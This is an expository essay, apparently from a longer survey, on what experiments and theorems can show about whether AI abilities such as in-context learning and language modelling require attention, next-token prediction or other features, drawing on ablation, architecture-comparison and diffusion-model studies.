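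The proof works by reduction, which shows that solving one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program predicts them appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by running the method on these examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

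In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that the two halves of this argument involve different sets of examples. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, while Perfect-vs-Chance can involve any examples that a computer could generate efficiently, including ones with labels scrambled by a cryptographic function. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on scrambled labels. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

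Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be wrong somewhere by applying it to a different task. The proof relies on only one fact about human behaviour, that a computer could generate it efficiently. One could therefore replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and conclude that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it over a decade ago. The proof would even apply to learning whether an image is brighter than a certain level, which is trivial.

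The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some set of examples, which may differ from one method to another. Van Rooij and colleagues need the stronger claim that every fast method fails on one particular set, human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares inferring the second claim from the first to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a family that is intractable in general, even though many puzzles in that family are easy.

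Defenders of the proof could reply that human behaviour is as varied as the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can bring any belief to bear on any new problem, and a person with a pencil can carry out a cryptographic calculation. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary procedures in their heads, since their working memory is small. If they use paper, a complete record of their behaviour would include what they wrote, and the intermediate steps might make the procedure much easier to learn. Removing those steps from the record may make the task impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but that isn't evidence about whether the person's thinking is learnable.

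The claim is also harder to believe because its standard of success is low. Writing is a form of human behaviour, and language models predict what people write next far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that their theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and that present performance cannot scale up. They may be right, but the theorem does not establish this for human situations, because its proof never uses any property that distinguishes those situations from scrambled labels.

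Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract but, as he acknowledges, does not show that human-like cognition is learnable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour precise enough to reason about, which nobody has. It would probably also have to account for the built-in leanings of particular learning methods, which can make a task easy for one method even when a blind search would be hopeless. Convolutional networks, for example, were designed around the structure of images, and they learned to classify the images in ImageNet. No theorem rules out a method whose leanings suit human cognition equally well, though there may be no such method.

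## What can experiments show about a requirement?

For most AI properties nobody has a relevant theorem, so the evidence for a requirement has to come from experiments. Two kinds of experiment are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both ablation. In one, they remove a part from a finished system and measure what it can no longer do. In the other, they train a new system without the part.

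If a trained language model can no longer translate when researchers switch off its eleventh layer, that model depends on the layer. But a ten-layer model trained from scratch might translate well, and researchers can find that out only by training one.

The two experiments can give very different results. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) evaluates methods for ranking the parts of an image by how much they matter to a classifier. The obvious test is to blank out the top-ranked parts and measure how far accuracy falls, but a classifier that has never seen images with blanks may fail because they look strange, even if the blanks hide nothing useful. The paper therefore recommends training a new classifier on the altered images. When the researchers did this, accuracy fell far less than without retraining. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the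 Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects that the new classifier can exploit leftover information that the original ignored, which makes the missing parts look less important than they were. The objection is fair if the experiment is meant to show what the original classifier used, but an experimenter testing what the task requires should look for a new classifier that finds another way to do it.

### "Necessary and sufficient" in biology

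Biologists have argued over similar experiments. Geneticists call a gene necessary for a process if disabling it stops the process, and sufficient if forcing it on makes the process happen too much, or at the wrong time or place. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) argue in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* that this usage is illogical and leads to mistaken conclusions, especially in neuroscience.

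Biologists often describe the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* as necessary and sufficient for a retina to develop. They do so because losing genes of this type causes severe defects in the retina, and such genes can induce extra eyes in the wrong places, as Baker, Weasner and colleagues note in *Eyeless/Pax6 initiates eye formation non-autonomously from the peripodial epithelium*. Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) reports the Yoshiharas' objection that if the gene were sufficient in the logical sense, a retina would develop wherever the gene was present. It does not, because other genes and factors are also needed. The Yoshiharas suggest "indispensable and inducing" instead, but would prefer scientists to spell out what each experiment showed.

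Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that the phrase is only shorthand for the results of two kinds of experiment. No biologist who calls a gene sufficient, they argue, means that it would work in a test tube of water. They also accept that a gene can be necessary for a process in this sense even if the process could occur without it under other experimental conditions.

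Anderson and Sternberg are probably right that the shorthand does little harm among geneticists, who know what it stands for. It is riskier in AI, where readers may well take "in-context learning requires attention" to mean that no architecture without attention can learn in context. Removing attention from a trained model doesn't test that claim.

Claims of sufficiency have the same problem. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that sufficiency is always conditional, and that a slightly different experiment can reverse the conclusion. For example, *MAPK Target Sites of Eyes Absent Are Not Required for Eye Development* reports that an altered version of another eye gene, *sine oculis*, can induce extra eyes on a fly's antenna but cannot restore the normal eye in flies whose own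 copy of the gene is defective.

Researchers can correctly find that a system depends on a part and still learn little about what that part does. Anderson and Sternberg compare petrol with the accelerator pedal. A car won't run without either, but pressing the pedal harder makes it go faster, while filling the tank does not. Similarly, removing the part of a language model that turns words into numbers would destroy the model's ability to reason, along with all its other abilities. To link a part to reasoning in particular, researchers need to check which other abilities the model loses without it, and whether strengthening the part improves reasoning.

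### When a removal seems to change nothing

A part can also matter a great deal even if removing it has little effect. Anderson and Sternberg warn that an animal may take days or weeks to recover from brain surgery, which gives other structures time to compensate. Briefly switching off a region with light can disrupt behaviour that survives permanent damage to the same region. The brief test is better evidence of what the intact animal uses, but testing the animal after it recovers better shows what the behaviour requires.

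Language models can compensate for the loss of a component immediately, without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with seven billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a particular person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for a different statement. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer. Other late layers, which normally suppress the model's favoured answer, suppressed it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and found similar compensation in several families of models. The compensation was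 erratic, and on some words the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one anyway. On their account, no spare part switches on. Some later components push against an earlier one all the time, and removing the earlier one leaves them with less to push against. In their formula, a later component contributes

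E(λ) = own + γλ

to the correct answer. Here λ is the strength of the earlier component's signal (1 when normal, 0 when absent, −1 when reversed), "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed number. If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the component counts against the correct answer by 2 in the normal model and in favour of it by 1 once the signal is gone. An experimenter who only deleted the signal would see what looked like a backup coming to the rescue.

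Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal by degrees to distinguish the two accounts. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas their formula predicts that the response changes linearly with the signal. In four language models judging statements true or false, lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. Sixty-eight of 81 later components responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. This is good evidence for these components, but the researchers had chosen them because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so compensation elsewhere may work differently.

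On either account, a small drop in performance after removing a part doesn't show that the part was unimportant in the intact model. It also doesn't show that a model could have learned the task without the part, because the compensating layers learned alongside it and might have developed differently without it.

### Learning without an advantage

*What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) explains what the second kind of experiment can show. Linguists disagree about whether children need inborn knowledge of grammar, or particular kinds of sentence, to learn a language. Warstadt and Bowman use the word "advantage" for anything, inborn or in the environment, that makes learning more likely. To find out whether an advantage is needed, researchers train a learner without it and test whether the learner acquires the target knowledge.

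If a learner without A still acquires the property, A was unnecessary for that learner in that setting. The result is likely to hold for children too, unless the learner had some other advantage that children lack, which may have made up for the loss of A.

If a learner without advantage A fails, A may be necessary, or the learner may have lacked something else that children have. To conclude that children need A, researchers would have to test a learner that lacks A but has every other relevant advantage of a child.

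In the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives," the clause about the girl is embedded three deep. To test whether learners must meet such sentences to know that "live" would be wrong at the end, researchers could delete them all from a model's training text and then test the model on the verb. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that children learn in a world they can see and touch, and have no inborn expectation that sentences have a nested structure. If the model also lacks that expectation and still spots the error, children don't need triply embedded sentences either. The model's inability to see or touch doesn't weaken this conclusion, because it only made the task harder. If the model fails, however, that inability might be the reason. Seeing whether a speaker is talking about one girl or several might help a learner work out singular and plural forms.

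This reasoning assumes that contact with the world can only help, as Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge. If learning to see took up capacity that a child could otherwise use for grammar, a text-only model might succeed where a child would fail. The assumption is plausible, but an experiment on the text-only model can't test it.

Warstadt and Bowman recommend looking for successes because it is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it everything a child has. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 200 billion words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by puberty, but researchers can train a model on only that much text. When models trained on child-sized amounts of text do worse than people on grammar tests, Warstadt and Bowman don't conclude that grammar must be inborn, because the models also lacked sights, sounds and conversation. They add that a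 success wouldn't prove that children learn grammar, since knowledge that a child could learn may still be inborn.

A claim about all possible AI systems is easier to refute than a claim about children, because the counterexample doesn't have to resemble a child. It can have any advantage except the one in dispute. If the claim is only that nobody can get the property within a certain budget, the counterexample has to stay within that budget. But a claim about all possible systems is even harder to prove than one about children, because it covers designs that nobody has thought of.

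### How a failed experiment can suggest a false requirement

Sometimes a system without the feature fails because its builders haven't adjusted anything else to suit the change. The training method BYOL uses unlabelled images to teach a network to give matching descriptions of two altered versions of the same image. The network could do this by giving every image the same description, which would be useless. Other methods prevent this by also pushing the descriptions of different images apart, but BYOL works without doing so.

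Some researchers suspected that BYOL's success depended on batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the numbers inside a network using averages over a group of images. These averages could indirectly introduce comparisons between images, and BYOL had failed when people removed the component. But *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020) reports 65.7% accuracy at classifying images without batch normalisation, once the researchers had changed the network's starting parameters. With a substitute that handles each image separately, accuracy rose to 73.9%, which they call competitive. Normalisation of some kind evidently helps, but BYOL does not need to compare images through these averages.

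Unequal data can have the same effect. *SPRING-5* (2026) compares ways of repairing the instructions that AI agents use to operate software tools. A method that read all the records of past attempts at once beat one that made repairs as it went along. The better method had also read more records, so the researchers reran it on fewer. It did worse with five records per group of tasks than with the full set, and worse still with three. At least part of its strength therefore came from the amount of evidence rather than from its design.

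A rival may also fail because it is too small, or because nobody has invested in it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better. Her main example is deep neural networks, which have many layers. Most of the necessary algorithms existed for decades before researchers widely accepted the approach. Ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks require, and popular programming languages such as LISP suited symbolic AI. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, turned out to handle these multiplications well. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

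Someone in 1995 could have run a fair comparison of neural networks and hand-written rules, with equal budgets, and still have drawn the wrong conclusion about what image recognition requires, because the result would have depended on the computers available at the time.

The same could be happening now. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about specialising hardware for transformers and neglecting text diffusion, which generates text by refining a whole passage over several rounds. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that once a family of models becomes popular, more people tune it and find better settings, so its results improve further.

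Almost any failed idea could have failed because of this kind of bad luck, so that possibility is a poor argument for any particular idea. Hooker herself says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her history is a reason to be less confident that a neglected alternative cannot work, but it gives little reason to expect the alternative to succeed.

### How a success can be a false counterexample

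A system may pass a test because it has memorised the answers. Warstadt and Bowman's sentence about the lawyer and the girl is on the web with the correct verb, so training data taken from recent web text may include it. Deleting triply embedded sentences from the training data wouldn't prove much if the test sentence stayed in.

A feature that an experiment removes may also still be present in another form. If the researchers deleted sentences with exactly three levels of embedding but kept those with four, the training data would still contain clauses embedded three deep. Similarly, a transformer that writes out its steps can play the shell game, so the game doesn't require a recurrent network. But the transformer isn't a counterexample to the claim that longer games require more sequential computation, because writing out the steps supplies that computation. And if the suspicion about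 batch normalisation had been right, BYOL would have been comparing images after all, and wouldn't have shown that a network can learn without such comparisons.

Other apparent counterexamples pass only because the test is too easy. Warstadt and Bowman describe an experiment in which a learner must label sentences by whether the main verb ends in "-ing". "The boy who hugged a cat is sneezing" is a yes, and "A boy who is hugging the cat sneezed" is a no. But in the training sentences, "the" comes before "a" in every yes case and in none of the no cases, so a learner can get them all right by checking only the order of these two words. To detect this shortcut, the experimenters use sentences such as "A rumor that the CEO lost is spreading", where the two rules give different answers. A learner that passes only the easier test is no counterexample to the claim that learning grammatical rules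 requires some built-in grammar.

Defenders of a requirement can abuse this point by demanding a harder test every time a system passes, so both sides should agree on the test before anyone runs it.

### What a strong negative result needs

If a system's failure is to count as evidence that a feature it lacks is required, the systems being compared should have had similar data, computation and size. Researchers often can't match all of these exactly, but they can rerun the winner with less, as *SPRING-5* did. They should also spend as much effort tuning the system without the feature as the one with it. Ideally, people who want the system without the feature to win should do some of its tuning.

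The trend across scales matters more than the result at any one scale. Suppose systems with attention score 60, 70 and 80 as computation increases tenfold at each step, while systems without it score 40, 55 and 70. The second group scores lower at every step, but it reaches 70 with ten times the computation the first group needed, so attention saves computation but is not required for a score of 70. If the second group had scored no better than guessing at all three scales, a requirement would be more plausible, though that group might still improve with more computation.

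Independent attempts guard against mistakes in one team's code. In *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), twelve programs that carry out the same research idea scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 questions, a difference of two questions. That small difference could decide a close comparison between two ideas, but a large and repeated failure is less likely to be a programming mistake. The attempts should also differ in design, since a dozen copies of one network with the same flaw are little better than a single attempt. For example, researchers have trained thirteen architectures on the same in-context learning tasks, which gives far more chances to find an exception to a supposed requirement than comparing two would.

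The most valuable addition is an explanation of why the rival fails, preferably one that predicts what would fix it. The recurrent network did little better than guessing at the shell game, and that result alone might have suggested that recurrence can't track swaps at all. The algebra of the network's memory update explained the failure and suggested doubling one coefficient, which fixed it.

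## Do language ability and in-context learning require attention or next-token prediction?

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, an architecture that uses attention, and nearly all were trained to predict the next token, so attention and next-token prediction can both look like requirements. Researchers have tested them separately by training networks without attention to predict the next token and by training transformers on a different objective.

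### Why attention looked indispensable

If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, a model that replies with the French may have learned the task from the examples. This is called in-context learning. GPT-2 showed early signs of it, and GPT-3 made it famous in 2020. Both are transformers, and nobody had designed their training to produce this ability. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) observe in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that it appeared in language models just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, so the new architecture was an obvious explanation.

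There was also a plausible mechanism, called an induction head, which needs two attention layers. The first marks each token with the token before it. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves what came next. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, this circuit helps the model predict "Curie" when "Marie" appears again. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) point out in *Is Attention Required for ICL?* that most controlled studies of in-context learning assumed a model with attention.

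Chan and colleagues compared architectures using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A network received eight characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then had to label a ninth. Each character always had the same label during training, so a network could either memorise the labels or find the ninth character among the first eight and copy its label. To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested it on two characters that weren't in its training data, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. A network that didn't use the examples would score 50%.

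With suitable training data, transformers passed. A simple recurrent network and an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory) never beat chance, although the researchers had matched them to the transformer in depth and parameter count and had searched widely for good settings. The recurrent networks were also worse than the transformer at memorising labels, so a stronger tendency to memorise doesn't explain their failure.

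### Thirteen architectures

Lee and colleagues tested many more designs. They trained three recurrent networks, two convolutional networks (which combine information from nearby positions), six newer designs that handle long sequences more cheaply than attention does, and two transformers. They trained all of them from scratch on artificial tasks in which every prompt posed a new problem, so that memorising old answers was useless. In associative recall, for example, a prompt might be "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b", and the correct continuation is 3. In linear regression, the prompt contains pairs of x and y that obey

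y = w · x

for some hidden list of weights w, and the model must work out y for a new x. In a third task, the model had to assign points to clusters.

All thirteen architectures learned in context on the easiest version of each task. They included the LSTM and the convolutional networks, which do not descend from attention. Two of the newer designs, RetNet and RWKV, descend from a simplified form of attention, so someone who thinks in-context learning requires attention might not accept them as counterexamples.

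The architectures differed more on harder versions of the tasks. At regression, RetNet, a newer design called Mamba, and both transformers matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method, when given 31 examples. Mamba scored highest at clustering when given 255 examples. Some of the older recurrent networks also did well on the harder tasks, but only with a few combinations of settings, and their average results were much worse.

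A single success without attention, even a lucky one, counts against the claim that in-context learning is impossible without it. But an engineer who wants a method that works on the first attempt will care more about the average result.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the Omniglot test. All three recurrent networks learned in context in their best runs, contrary to what Chan and colleagues had found. The researchers attribute this to luck in their search over settings, since the same networks failed on average. RetNet, one of the best performers on the other tasks, succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs. Of the thirteen networks, only LightConv, a convolutional network, never succeeded. The researchers suspect this is because LightConv combines nearby positions by the same rule at every step, whereas the other convolutional network, which did succeed, adjusts its rule to the current input.

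No architecture was good at everything. Lee and colleagues trained the models on prompts with at most 31 examples before the question, then gave them up to about a thousand. Performance levelled off or fell with the extra examples, whereas a good learner should improve. It fell most sharply for the transformers and several of the newer designs, and was more stable for the older recurrent networks.

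These models were tiny, most with no more than about 500,000 parameters. Lee and colleagues also trained models with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories and gave them prompts in which characters were happy or sad. Accuracy improved slightly with more examples, but the researchers doubted that the models were learning from them, and most failed when the examples swapped the two words. The study is therefore strong evidence that in-context learning on artificial tasks doesn't require attention, but it is only weak evidence about the kind of in-context learning GPT-3 became famous for. Larger models provide better evidence about language ability in general. In Li and Merrill's comparison, a purely recurrent network with a billion parameters predicted text about as well as a transformer, though it was worse at continuing repeated phrases.

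*State Space Attention* (2026) lists three requirements for accurate retrieval from a limited memory: the relevant information must fit, the network must learn to keep it, and the network must learn to use the question to find it again. The recurrent networks that failed the Omniglot test could have lacked any of these, but since some later succeeded, learning must have been at least part of the problem.

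### What the training data contribute

Transformers also fail to learn in context if they train on the wrong data. Chan and colleagues varied the data and found that two properties had to be present together. One is burstiness, meaning that items come in clusters. For example, a surname may be rare in English overall but occur ten times in one newspaper article. In the bursty Omniglot sequences, the character being tested appeared three times among the first eight characters. The other property is a large number of rare classes. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened memorisation.

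Giving a character several possible labels helped in-context learning, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. Using twenty people's handwriting for each character instead of one fixed image also helped. This surprised the researchers because the variation makes the task harder, but it evidently hindered memorisation more than it hindered learning from the examples.

Most of these transformers either memorised or learned in context, whereas large language models do both. Chan and colleagues could get both from one model by making some characters much more common than others, in proportion to

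1 / rank<sup>α</sup>.

With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the most common, and the hundredth most common appears a hundredth as often. At that value the model memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from examples. With α = 0 it memorised almost nothing, and with values above 1 it lost the ability to learn in context. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same kind of distribution, with α close to 1.

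In the Omniglot experiments, the evidence that burstiness is necessary is stronger than the evidence that attention is. When Lee and colleagues removed all the bursty prompts, none of the thirteen architectures learned in context. But burstiness is probably just one way to meet a more general condition, which is that earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later parts. The regression prompts met that condition without any repeated items. If the examples in a prompt never help with the answer, training does not reward a network for using them.

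In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined how the data determine what a transformer learns. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. A network could predict the next state by memorising the tables, working out which chain it was reading and looking up the probabilities. Or it could count what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also works for chains it has never seen.

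The networks memorised the chains when the training data contained only a few, but learned to count, using an induction head, when it contained many. With an intermediate number, they first learned to count, then lost this ability as training continued and they memorised the chains. Chan and colleagues had seen a similar fading in some of their models. A transformer's ability to learn in context can therefore depend on how varied its training data were and when training stopped.

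Memorisation used a different circuit, which summarises the whole sequence and passes the summary to later layers. Gibson and colleagues showed with a simplified model that this second circuit can also handle unfamiliar chains under some conditions. So induction heads may not be the only mechanism for in-context learning in transformers. Networks without attention must use yet another mechanism. Lee and colleagues found that, during training, most of their architectures, including ones with no attention heads, abruptly got better at using earlier text, as transformers do when induction heads form. They left open what the equivalent mechanism is.

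### Learning to fill in masked text

All the language models in Lee and colleagues' study learned by next-token prediction. A model trained this way is called autoregressive. It treats the probability of a text as a product,

p(x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>3</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) × …,

and it writes by choosing one token after another from left to right.

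A masked diffusion language model learns by restoring hidden tokens. For each training text, the method picks a number t at random between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability t. The network then predicts all the blanks at once from the tokens that remain, and its loss is

−(1/t) × the sum, over the blanks, of log p(correct token | visible tokens).

If a share t of a text's n tokens is masked, the text has about tn blanks, so dividing its loss by t gives lightly and heavily masked texts about the same weight. Older masked models such as BERT hid a fixed share of the tokens. Varying the share from almost none to all teaches the network to generate text from a fully masked sequence, and makes the average loss an upper bound on the model's true prediction loss.

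To write an eight-token reply in four rounds, the model starts with eight blanks after the prompt. It predicts all eight, keeps the two predictions with the highest confidence and resets the other six to blanks. In the next round it predicts those six with the first two in view, keeps two more, and so on. An autoregressive model would need eight rounds, one per token.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues built LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). They compared it with two of Meta's autoregressive models, LLaMA3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and LLaMA2 7B, trained on 2 trillion. On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, LLaDA scored 65.9, LLaMA3 65.4 and LLaMA2 45.9. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, they scored 49.8, 57.6 and 37.3 respectively, with three examples. LLaDA beat LLaMA2 on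 nearly all of fifteen tests and was roughly level with LLaMA3 overall. It also did better than GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse, which is difficult for models that learn only from left to right.

The three models had different training data, and Nie and colleagues think this explains some of LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses. So they also trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's data. With equal computation, the two kinds of model did about equally well across six tests. Next-token prediction is therefore not necessary for language ability at the level of a good 2024 model of this size. The evidence on in-context learning is less direct, because a model can use the examples in an MMLU prompt only to learn the answer's format.

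LLaDA uses a transformer to fill in the blanks, so it is not evidence against the need for attention. Its only important architectural change is that each position can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Lee and colleagues' recurrent language models are evidence against the need for attention, but not against the need for next-token prediction. Both results are consistent with the claim that language ability requires at least one of the two. Refuting that claim would require training a capable model that had neither.

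LLaDA's objective is also closer to next-token prediction than it looks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that the diffusion loss equals the average loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in random order. LLaDA drops the left-to-right order but still learns by predicting missing text from the rest. Nie and colleagues argue that in-context learning and instruction following come from the broader principle of fitting the probability distribution of text. They may be right, but LLaDA's results can't confirm this, because the autoregressive models it matches follow the same principle.

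### Diffusion models in 2026

Many later diffusion models are weaker counterexamples than LLaDA because they began as autoregressive ones. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares eight recent models. Among the larger ones, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only LLaDA was trained from scratch. Dream, SDLM and Fast-dLLM started with the parameters of an autoregressive model.

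Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer changes a model's internal representation of a text. LLaDA's early layers change it very little. When the researchers skipped six layers, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems, while the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 kept only 42% after losing four. Dream, which started from Qwen2.5, still resembled it closely despite its diffusion training, so its abilities could come from next-token prediction. That can't explain LLaDA's abilities, because LLaDA was trained from scratch with diffusion. Its different internal organisation suggests that it reaches similar scores in a different way. Goel and colleagues knew of no other diffusion model trained from scratch that was comparable to autoregressive models, so the case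 that next-token prediction isn't required at this scale depends heavily on LLaDA.

The main attraction of diffusion is speed. Wang and colleagues cite developers' reports that some diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models at similar accuracy, and that some commercial systems are up to ten times as fast. Most large diffusion models now generate blocks of 4 to 32 tokens from left to right, using diffusion to fill in the tokens within each block. This restores part of the left-to-right order that LLaDA's training dropped.

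### Possible but more expensive

An earlier study found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models, with up to 2.1 billion parameters, to check this figure.

| Type of diffusion model | Training computation, as a multiple of an autoregressive model's |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored by the upper bound on its loss | 17.8 |
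| The same models, scored by their exact loss | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with separate networks for reading and filling in | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, with separate networks | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, with separate networks | 3.0 |

The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 comes only from better measurement. The upper bound scores a model on random orders that it never uses when generating text, while the exact score follows the order the model selects. The other reductions come from changing the model. Smaller blocks make it more autoregressive, and with single-token blocks it would be predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language. On these figures, left-to-right order is unnecessary, but training a model entirely without it takes about thirteen times as much compute.

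This seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues' finding that LLaDA performed about as well as autoregressive models given equal computation. Nie and colleagues reply that prediction loss is an indirect guide to performance on tests. Their largest models also used up to a thousand times more computation than those behind the original figure. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models that predicted text better also generally scored higher on tests, and the autoregressive models did best. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. LLaDA did well on MMLU and school mathematics but lagged on PIQA, a test of physical common sense and one of the eight tests Wang and colleagues averaged.

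Which method is more efficient also depends on whether data or computation is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which diffusion eventually overtook next-token prediction when models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. A laboratory with plenty of computation and little data might therefore prefer diffusion.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made a similar estimate for attention in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. At a loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer. At a loss of 2.5, which is harder to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

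The gap grows because the two architectures improve at different rates. Suppose that with computation C, a transformer's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by aC<sup>−α</sup>, and an LSTM's by bC<sup>−β</sup>. To match the transformer, the LSTM needs computation D such that bD<sup>−β</sup> = aC<sup>−α</sup>, which gives

D/C = (b/a)<sup>1/β</sup> × C<sup>α/β − 1</sup>.

If α and β are equal, the LSTM needs a fixed multiple of the transformer's computation to match it at every scale. If α is larger, the multiple keeps growing. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, for example, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in computation. The diffusion models seem closer to the equal-rate case. Their improvement curves are nearly parallel to the autoregressive one, so their disadvantage was roughly constant over the range Wang and colleagues measured.

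Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate to a training budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which was typical for notable models in 2023 according to the general trend. (The largest models of that year used far more.) At that scale, an LSTM would need about 352 times as much compute to match an early transformer. If the transformer cost $100,000 to train, an equally good LSTM would cost about $35 million. The LSTM would still be possible in principle, but hardly anyone would pay for it. An engineer choosing between these two architectures could then reasonably say that this level of ability requires attention, but the claim would rest on an unstated assumption about the budget.

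The exact multiples are uncertain. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, so the figures for 2017 and 2023 lie far outside the measured range, and a small error in either exponent would change them a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM with a single layer because two layers did worse in their tests, but they left out improved versions. They also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, since people have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. But their factor of 77 is close to an earlier estimate of 60. Counting operations may also understate the transformer's advantage, because an LSTM has to process text in order and so can't make full use of chips that do many calculations at once.

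Newer models without attention can do better than an old LSTM. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares transformers with modern linear models, which are recurrent designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. One of its artificial tasks measures reasoning depth. The prompt lists which item follows which in a shuffled arrangement, and the model must name the item that comes, say, eight places after a given one, without writing out any steps.

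Allen-Zhu first gave every architecture the same small addition, which he calls a Canon layer. It mixes each token's representation with those of the few tokens just before it. With this layer, a linear model called GLA went from following one step to following four. Mamba2, another linear model, already contained a similar component, and did no better than plain GLA without it. Someone comparing the models without Canon layers would have credited Mamba2's whole design with an advantage that came mostly from this one component.

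With Canon layers in all the models, the linear models could store about 40% more factual knowledge than the transformers, but the transformers could reason two to four times as deeply. The linear models made errors when compressing information into memory and retrieving it, and these errors built up with each step, even though the models had far more memory than the task needed. Allen-Zhu expects hybrids of the two designs to avoid much of the problem.

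These differences were hard to see in ordinary language models. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, and changing only the random starting point or the data order could move test scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. Every model, including the transformers, failed at even two-step reasoning. The advantage in depth applies only to reasoning that a model does internally, without writing down each intermediate item.

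## Does generalising to new combinations require built-in symbols or program search?

The dispute over whether a neural network is the right kind of machine at all is older than the disputes over attention and next-token prediction, which are about what kind of neural network to train. It took its modern form in the 1980s, when supporters of neural networks, known as connectionists, proposed them as models of the mind.

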